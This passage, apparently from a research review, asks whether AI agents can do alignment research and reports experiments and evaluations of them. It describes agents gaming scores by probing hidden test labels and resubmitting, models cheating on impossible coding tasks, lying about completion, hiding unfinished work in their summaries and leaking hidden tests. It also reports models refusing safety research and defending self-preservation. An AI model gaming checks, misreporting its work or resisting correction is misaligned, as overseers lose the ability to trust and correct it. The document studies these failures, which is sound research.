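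The comparison with security is a good reason to doubt that judgement transfers automatically from average-case to worst-case work. It is a weaker reason to think that alignment will always need separate researchers. Programmers do become security engineers, and they can practise, because they can see whether an attack gets into the system. Many alignment projects aren't worst-case work. For example, training a chatbot to flatter its users less often mostly means improving its average behaviour. The skills probably differ most where alignment researchers need to think like an attacker and can't find out whether they have succeeded.

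### Skill, aim and supervision

Feedback is part of supervision, meaning whatever a laboratory does to judge and correct a researcher's work. Supervision is separate from the researcher's skill and her aim. Suppose two equally gifted forecasters are both trying their best, one predicting tomorrow's rain and the other the state of the world in a hundred years. On their first day at work, they differ only in that the first will soon find out whether she was right.

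After ten years, the two forecasters will also differ in skill. The rain forecaster has had thousands of corrections and knows how far to trust her judgement. The other may have become more fluent and confident without becoming more accurate. So a difference in supervision can become a difference in skill, in AI systems as well as in people.

Poor supervision can also affect what an AI system is trying to do. Suppose developers reward an agent whenever reviewers approve its safety reports, and the reviewers often miss a certain kind of error. The agent may adopt their mistaken standards as its own, in which case it is trying to do good research but lacks the judgement. Or it may learn to write whatever the reviewers will approve, and its reports might look the same. In the second case it isn't really trying to do what the laboratory wants, even if it has no long-term plan and isn't scheming.

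This complicates the view that an able AI system would do good alignment research if it tried. A defender of that view could reply that supervision matters only for training a system and finding out what it is like, and that a system with the ability and the right aim would do good research even if nobody could check it. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the system would acquire good judgement about questions on which nobody could correct it.

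The best reply for those who think the skills are the same is that judgement generalises, so a system might learn it from research that can be checked and apply it to research that can't. Carlsmith thinks developers may well automate poorly supervised work this way, training AI systems on clear measures until their general ability is good enough. He worries that this could require more powerful systems, which are more likely to scheme.

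Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. AI systems already write well, but this doesn't show that training on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones, because people are good judges of writing and developers can train for it directly. For hard-to-supervise tasks, developers would need an easier substitute. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design a test that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may get very good at predicting their results and still be a poor designer. Developers also can't measure whether the training has carried over, because they can't judge the designs.

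The other option is to improve the supervision itself, for instance by having AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge, or by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could assess new research in string theory, however finely the job was divided. He is more hopeful about experts checking expert-level alignment research, since the gap in expertise is much smaller. Bowkis and colleagues see the difficulty as combining the separate assessments, because a judge may assess each paper correctly and still not know how much the papers depend on one another.

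People already find it hard to supervise alignment research by other people. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good by careful reasoning) spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano. Yudkowsky says that both of them are honest and that people still can't work out who is right. If he is correct, a laboratory that trains an AI system to match "top human experts" in alignment must first decide which experts to match.

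### Whether alignment research demands dangerous ability

Yudkowsky has a different objection, which he made in late 2021 in emails with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was summarising a debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the emails. According to them, Ngo had suggested that people might build narrow AI systems that do better alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world, and that such systems could plausibly be safe. Yudkowsky replied that they would be dangerous because of the "lethally powerful work they are doing", however they did it. He wrote that asking for a weak, safe system that can do work strong enough to save the world is like asking for water that isn't wet.

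He thinks people miss this because "AI that helps with alignment" can mean several things. It might mean a system that could write the textbook of the future on how to build a safe superintelligence, which would be capable enough to solve the problem but also to kill everyone. It might mean help with literature reviews, which is safe but won't change much. Or it might mean using training tricks to translate a network's internal workings into human language, which is what Shah said he meant. Yudkowsky expected this translation to give people better evidence that their AI systems were planning to kill them, but no way to stop them. Shah disagreed, and mentioned adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave) as a way to change the system rather than only observe it.

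If Yudkowsky is right, the two fields might still draw on the same kind of intelligence, but the alignment research that matters would need much more of it. An AI system could then be an excellent capabilities researcher and still be unable to solve alignment. Any system able to solve it would be too dangerous to rely on unless its aims were already good. Aims would therefore be very important, and a laboratory could not safely get the ability first and deal with the aims afterwards. Rogero's *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025) defends a similar position.

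Christiano replies that useful help will come earlier and in smaller pieces. He expects AI systems to contribute in small ways, by generating ideas, noticing problems with them and suggesting changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He has set his own priorities accordingly. *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* quotes him as saying that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is about as important as humans doing the research themselves.

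This is much closer to the same-skills view, since it assumes that what speeds up one field will speed up the other. But Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, which he says he gives mostly without argument, also includes some points against that view. He observes that researchers in other fields tend to pick problems that are just within reach, whereas people chose alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure that it is solvable. He thinks that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems. An AI system trained on the habits of successful researchers could easily drift the same way. Alignment research may therefore require more skill at picking the right problem than capabilities research does.

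Christiano also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. He says that in almost every area of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. This is a fair presumption, and it covers much alignment research, such as an improved method for training out a known fault. But Bowkis and colleagues' argument gives reason to doubt that it covers safety assessments, because reviewers would be checking work that training had shaped to get past them.

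The same qualification applies to Christiano's answer on sandbagging. Yudkowsky often imagines AI systems that hide what they can do while waiting for a chance to cause trouble. Christiano replies that constantly training systems to do impressive things will select against those that hold back. That seems right for work people can recognise as impressive, but such training gives much less protection on conceptual questions, where a mediocre answer and a brilliant one may earn the same reward.

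*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how Christiano's gradual picture could extend to superintelligence. AI systems about as capable as human experts would at first face an alignment problem quite similar to ours, because they might start by building a system only slightly stronger than themselves. If people had aligned these expert-level systems, the systems might align their successors with much the same methods, and no generation would need the enormous leap in ability that worries Yudkowsky.

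A chain of AI systems in which each aligns its successor breaks at the first system that can build its successor but can't align it. If alignment and capabilities research take the same skills to the same degree, no system should be in that position, and each one only needs to try to align its successor. But if alignment requires better judgement or more ability at some step, the system at that step could be well-meaning, believe it had aligned its successor, and be wrong.

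## Experiments that give AI research agents alignment problems

If alignment and capabilities research need the same skills, an AI agent built for general research should do well on alignment problems without special training. In two experiments from 2026, agents beat human researchers on alignment problems where a program could score the result. When agents had to answer an open research question and write a paper about it, experts rejected the papers. The rejections are evidence that alignment needs different skills only if agents do better on open questions outside alignment.

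### Training out ten known faults

Chen and colleagues gave their agents ten faults to reduce in small models, which had between 2 and 7 billion weights. Besides sycophancy, the faults included deception, seeking power, revealing private information and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each fault, the researchers picked a model with plenty of room to improve. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel.

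Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, for example, closes half the gap. The program then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 34%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or about 17%. A method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark to score above zero overall.

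The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not use a stronger model to write training data. About three-quarters of their methods trained the small model partly on its own answers. On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains varied a lot, though. The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap, and the best against sycophancy closed about 26%.

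These results depended partly on human judgement about which benchmarks to use. In a separate run, agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. In a similar run on jailbreaks, some high-scoring methods also taught the model to refuse harmless requests, and in the most extreme case it complied with only 6% of them. Chen and colleagues write that it is hard to predict which benchmark will produce a method that works more widely. For the main experiment, people had chosen several benchmarks per fault and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each one.

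Even when several benchmarks were used, a higher score on them did not always mean better behaviour. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which an AI system invents a scenario, tries to provoke the fault in conversation, and grades the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method at the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1, one in the middle scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with most of the improvement reached by the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per fault, so they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

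#### What the training cost the models

A model can become safer by becoming less capable, so the researchers also tested general capability with 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with instructions that a program could check. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

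With so few questions, the intervals are wide enough that a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop on all ten probably isn't. Chen and colleagues write that their methods "largely" preserve capability, which is fairer than "while preserving capability" in the version on Anthropic's blog.

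#### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30 training methods covering seven of the ten faults. The research team then implemented these methods and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

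This comparison favours the agents. The humans never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck pushes it upwards. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so on those the agents only had to find a method that worked at all. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better, with stronger incentives and more time and resources.

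Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from a researcher's proposal with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the scores were similar. One reason may be that people and agents drew on the same published work. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used versions of a single approach that builds on earlier research. This is reasonable support for the view that alignment and capabilities research take the same skills, but only for faults that alignment researchers had already studied well.

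The test closest to a laboratory's own work used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. It spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising against the same audit.

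Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they tested only three kinds of general ability. They also point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. The agents would have nothing to optimise against for such faults, even if a fault became dangerous in a stronger model.

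### A weak model teaching a stronger one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small-scale version of this problem to work on, with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one 4 billion. The weak model labeled examples, often wrongly, and the strong model had to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

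The score is called the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's accuracy after weak supervision − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model picks the preferred reply 60% of the time, and the strong model would pick it 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 64.6% after learning from the weak model, it has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, for a score of 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, the score is 0.97.

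The scores of 0.23 and 0.97 are real results, but the percentages in the example are invented. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings and code with one another. They worked a combined 800 hours, and the run cost about $18,000.

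This comparison is uneven in a different way. Wen's two humans could see their scores and keep adjusting, but they were tuning other people's methods and could have worked at most 336 hours, even without sleep. Chen's humans could invent a method but not revise it. Good researchers normally invent methods and revise them, and neither experiment compares agents with people who work that way.

Humans also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times the human figure, compared with about four times for agents that had them. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas made no difference, but how specific the guidance was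 may explain the difference. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to try, the results were much worse. Vague suggestions may help by leading agents to try different ideas without committing them to a plan.

#### Gaming the score

The agents found several ways to raise their score without solving the problem, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. On a coding task, where the models had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs and read off the answer. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score went up. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

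Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries like these. It was harder to stop the agents from exploiting unlimited submissions. Some trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune against the test set, so part of the 0.97 may be specific to those examples. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

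Chen and colleagues ran a stricter system, and their monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. None of the methods they reported came from a flagged attempt.

#### Trying the methods elsewhere

The best test of a method found this way is a new problem. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods for judging chatbot replies on mathematics and coding, allowing some changes to the settings but none to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse.

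Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they didn't implement the idea well enough, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements. But they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents work with.

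Weak-to-strong supervision is an alignment problem because of what researchers want to use it for. The agents had to raise a model's accuracy using unreliable training labels, a task that a capabilities team could also have set them. Anthropic writes that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", and denies that the result makes current models general-purpose alignment scientists. The experiment therefore supports the claim that alignment and capabilities research need the same skills, but for a kind of problem where that claim was already most plausible.

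Anthropic also suggests that agents may not need much research taste (a sense of which ideas are likely to work) if they can run huge numbers of cheap experiments. This is a reasonable account of both successes, but it depends on the agents having a reliable way to tell which experiments worked.

### Open questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research without a score. They gave it the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public, so it could not look up the answers. They asked it to write its own paper on each question, good enough for the same conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They could judge the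 work in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

One question, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is whether people can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights. This bears on safety because such traits can affect, for example, how readily a model cheats during training. The other question, from ordinary machine learning, is how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

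Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further money for computing. The original authors gave these scores:

| | Chatbot personalities (safety) | Alarm for changed data (general machine learning) |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall, out of 6** | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| **Quality, out of 4** | 2 | 1 |
| **Clarity, out of 4** | 1 | 2 |
| **Significance, out of 4** | 2 | 2 |
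| **Originality, out of 4** | 3 | 2 |

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought that the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the agents had trouble deciding what their results meant and what to do next.

The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly based on small experiments with artificial data. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that nobody could build the kind of alarm it had been looking for. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this step "a huge leap".

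Feedback from an AI reviewer did not help the agents much. Each agent could ask another AI system to review its draft, and over fifteen rounds of revision that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think that AI reviewers might therefore be useful for training better research agents. They also admit that these reviewers may reject everything, since the reviewers were never given a good paper.

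The team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same failures appeared. This agent used some data that had changed in the real world, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

These results warrant caution. The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed to find an answer. However, the reviewers mainly objected to the choice of data and the reasoning, and the agents had the time and money to do better on both.

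### Whether the missing judgement is peculiar to alignment

Agents have also beaten human baselines on capabilities problems that have a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by the company Prime Intellect, whose agents outperformed a human baseline at training a small language model quickly.

| | Capabilities or general machine learning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **A program scores the result** | Agents exceeded a human baseline at training a small language model quickly | Agents beat the human baselines of Chen and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues |
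| **Experts judge a paper** | The original authors rejected the paper on the alarm | The original authors rejected the paper on chatbot personalities |

The results differ between the rows but not between the columns. If agents lacked some judgement that only alignment research needs, the paper on personalities should have been clearly worse than the one on the alarm. Instead, it scored slightly better, and the agents failed in much the same ways on both. This is some evidence that agents lack a general ability to run open-ended projects, whatever the field.

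These scores are weak evidence because they leave little room for a difference to show. Both papers scored near the bottom of the reviewers' scale, which could hide a real gap between the fields, and the score of 0.97 on weak-to-strong supervision is close to the maximum. Each paper also had different reviewers, and a one-point gap between the papers means very little.

The personalities question is also a mild example of alignment research, since experiments can answer much of it. People who reject the same-skills view have in mind more fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether good results on a test would hold when a model could do serious harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists another, steering a whole body of research, which includes deciding which directions deserve more effort. None of the experiments tested agents on either task. Kirgis and colleagues' results make it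 hard to believe that the agents they tested would do these tasks well, but the results don't show that alignment needs a different kind of judgement.

The agents' lack of originality may be partly a failure of elicitation. Chen and colleagues reran their experiment on two faults, this time letting agents try an idea only if an AI judge rated it sufficiently surprising. The judges rated the new winning methods much more novel than the earlier ones, and more novel than the human ideas. In Petri audits, the new method was much safer than the old one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So agents can produce unusual ideas when required to, but they still need a good test for choosing which ones to keep.

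None of these studies tests the same agents on alignment and capabilities tasks of similar length and difficulty whose results are equally easy to check. Chen's main experiment and Kirgis's both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference between success and failure isn't just due to one model being stronger. But the problems, tools and judges differed. The experiments therefore can't show whether an agent that is good at capabilities research is equally good at alignment research, or how large any gap would be.

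These experiments also can't show whether an agent was doing its best. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more appealing conclusion. The agents usually dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them. That makes deception less likely, but an agent that stops with half its budget unspent could have run out of ideas or stopped trying, and the logs don't clearly show which.

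## Evidence on what AI systems try to do when given research

An AI system skilled enough to do alignment research might still try to earn a good grade instead of getting a good result, refuse the work, or accept it and covertly sabotage it. Evaluators have often seen grade-seeking. They have also seen refusals, at rates that vary widely between models and tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has looked for sabotage of safety research and has not found a model that starts it unprompted.

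### Cheating on impossible tasks

One way to study a model's aim is to give it a task that no amount of skill can solve. Anthropic gives its models coding problems that they cannot solve honestly and counts how often they try to pass the tests by cheating. A model trying to do the job properly would report that the task is impossible, while one trying only to pass the tests would have to cheat.

The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results for five models. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model.)

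| Model | Cheating with no special instruction | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

All ten figures are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts for each. If so, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 differ by only three attempts in the first column, which could easily be chance. The fall in Opus 4.7's cheating from 18 attempts to five is probably not due to chance.

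The explicit instruction cut Opus 4.7's cheating rate from 45% to 12.5%, so the model could usually recognise a cheat and avoid it. Lack of skill therefore doesn't explain most of the original cheating. The model may have cared more about passing than about doing what the developers wanted, or it may have taken the absence of a rule as permission. The second would be a misunderstanding, which Christiano's definition allows an aligned assistant to have. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the cheating that continued after the instruction.

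Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes a similar Anthropic test in which models had to operate a computer through its graphical interface. With the instruction not to cheat, Mythos Preview's cheating rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 (*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*). A lack of skill is unlikely to explain the increase. A model that can't tell whether its program works might make a false claim sincerely, but GPT-5.5 is the better programmer of the two.

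*Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites both the 45% and the 29%, and notes that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. Impossible tasks are the extreme case, and models seem to behave much better on ordinary work. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed its own internal coding sessions from a point partway through with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had another model grade any misconduct from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse, but nearly all its misconduct was minor. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. Some of the increase came from GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own, or acting when the user had only asked a question. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding work.

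AI systems also cheat on tasks that can be solved. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Research is also more like the impossible tasks than like everyday programming, since researchers often don't know in advance whether a problem has a solution.

### Overselling unfinished work

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult projects, they often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down what had gone wrong. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper about language models and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts of the project and didn't mention this in its report.

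On another occasion, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style that would let him interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed, because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

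Greenblatt saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, though he had also started giving it harder tasks. On some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time. Cheating was most common on very hard tasks that no program could grade cleanly, when a way to cheat was similar to a legitimate step and the instructions didn't specifically rule it out. For instance, it might be reasonable to simulate one stage of a cyberattack while working on another, but the models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as full successes. Greenblatt could often prevent the worst cheating by spelling out what counted as cheating and having the models check for it regularly, but they still overstated their progress in milder ways.

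Having a second AI system review the work helps, but the write-up often misleads the reviewer. Reviewers miss cheating much more often unless told what kind to look for. Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less.

He guesses that developers reward work that looks good on tasks they can't check well, and that the models have learned habits that make them appear successful across many kinds of task. He compares this to motivated reasoning in people. He does not think the models are scheming, and he doubts that they actively plan to appear successful.

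These are the impressions of one experienced user, Greenblatt, who gives few counts. He deliberately works at the edge of what the models can do, and he expects people who closely supervise ordinary coding to see much less of this. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, probably one of the company employees Greenblatt was arguing against, objected to the post's tone but did not dispute its specific claims.

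### Telling a wrong aim from a lack of skill

Opus 4.5's failure to convert the program has two possible explanations. The job may have been too hard, and the model may not have realised its work was incomplete. Or the model may have known this and written a summary that hid it. In the two-by-two table of ability and trying, the first explanation would make the model unable and the second would make it able but not trying.

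When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had carried out the conversion, it said no. Models typically gave the same answer when he asked whether they had followed all their instructions. In another project, a model built a set of test questions that accidentally gave away part of the answer. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately found the mistake. Since these models could identify their errors as soon as he asked, they had the knowledge to report them earlier.

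This is good evidence of a wrong aim, but the question itself may prompt some of the admissions. Greenblatt notes that models sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that there is one. One model repeatedly asked him where the issue was when there wasn't any. A model's admission is therefore stronger evidence if the model also says, when asked, that its sound work is sound. Spotting a mistake when someone points you towards it is also easier than noticing it unprompted. Greenblatt is unsure how to interpret a reviewer that overlooks another agent's cheating, but thinks an agent's failure to mention its own cheating is more clearly misalignment.

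Another useful test is whether a failure goes away when the incentive changes. When an AI reviewer told Opus 4.5 that part of a task was missing, the model often made excuses, such as time constraints that didn't exist. It was much more responsive when a human user even hinted at missing work. The model had the same skills in both cases, and only the audience was different. Greenblatt also advises against mentioning a budget unless it is very high, because the models use it as an excuse to stop early. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had a fixed budget, so there is some reason to suspect they could have done more.

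But a change that improves an agent's work may also make the task easier. Greenblatt got better results by splitting projects into small tasks and giving each one to a fresh agent. That would help an agent that was trying to get out of the work as much as one that had lost track of a long project. Only a change that gives no help with the task itself can distinguish these two cases. Greenblatt came closer to this by requiring agents to state that they had thoroughly completed the task before they could exit. This made them more careful, but some made the statement when it was false. Where the problems were worst, his combined measures fixed about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one.

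The direction of the errors also matters, because honest mistakes should sometimes make work look worse than it is. Greenblatt virtually never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job. When a model did admit failure, it tended to blame something outside its control or to claim that a difficult but probably achievable result was impossible. The agent that declared Kirgis and colleagues' alarm impossible did something similar.

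One-sided errors can also come from bad judgement, if a model has adopted the standards of graders who overrate weak work. Such a model would defend its work when asked about it. So if a model makes one-sided errors and readily admits them when asked, that suggests a wrong aim. If it defends them, the cause could be either bad judgement or concealment.

Greenblatt thinks that models' pursuit of apparent success currently harms safety research only modestly more than capabilities research. He sees a larger difference in a related problem, where models barely seem to try on conceptual work that is very hard to check. He gives a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be much rarer within a year on comparable tasks, because it also hinders capabilities research and commercial work. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist where human experts often disagree. An alignment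 project could therefore go worse than a capabilities project that required the same skills, because its graders were easier to satisfy.

### How cheating spoils a measure of skill

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's skill by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes on half its attempts. A task's length is how long it takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

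METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

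METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The second column below shows what each method implies about the cheating attempts if we read its result as a measure of ability.

| Treatment of cheating | What it implies | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's normal rule) | The model could not have solved these tasks honestly | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
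| Discard the attempts | It would have done as well on these tasks as on the others | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | It could have solved them all honestly | Over 270 hours | Not given; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if we discard those attempts. The model's real ability is somewhere between 30% and 80%, depending on how many of the five it could have solved by trying, which we can't tell from the scores. Discarding the attempts probably leaves an easier set of tasks, because models tend to cheat more on hard ones. METR found that this option left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

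A time horizon is meant to measure skill, but METR calculates it from test results, which show skill only if the model was trying to do the intended task. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than twentyfold depending on what METR assumed about attempts in which the model was trying to do something else. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so the same model could get a different time horizon from differently worded tests.

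The testing of GPT-5.6 Sol is a problem for the idea of a motivational milestone. The testers had to know something about what the model was trying to do before they could say how able it was, whereas the same-skills view suggests that a laboratory could first establish that a system can do research and then ask whether it is trying. Scores can also be too low because a model underperforms on purpose, as the forum thread *GPT5.5 released* implies some earlier OpenAI models did in Apollo Research's tests.

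METR considers none of its three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and on the general trend in AI progress, to conclude that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misconduct. So less cheating would not by itself show that a model's aims had improved.

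### Refusing to do safety research

Refusals are easier to interpret because the model openly declines. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company, on tasks that involved improving, changing or monitoring an AI model's behaviour. They ran the tests with a modified version of Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used for their audits. A copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the output of any commands the assistant ran.

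The researchers varied the purpose of the work separately from the method. Some tasks had a safety purpose, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing that hadn't happened. Others had an ordinary purpose, such as improving a model's mathematics. Both kinds used the same methods, including writing training examples and summarising experimental results.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused the safety tasks but refused the ordinary ones much less often. Opus 4.1 refused far less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Whether the research was on the assistant itself or another model made no overall difference.

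This comparison comes closer than most to holding skill constant. A model that will write training examples to improve another model's mathematics has most of the skill it needs to write examples that weaken that model's drive to preserve itself. When it does the first and refuses the second, the likely reason is the purpose of the work rather than a lack of skill. But Souly and colleagues compared only the models' willingness to do the two kinds of task, not the quality of their work.

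When the models refused, they sometimes objected to the research itself, for example by insisting that self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping. At other times they objected to their own role, stating that an AI system shouldn't help to train itself, or change a model already in use, without proper human approval. A laboratory might well want this caution in its systems, so a refusal does not always show that a system has the wrong aim.

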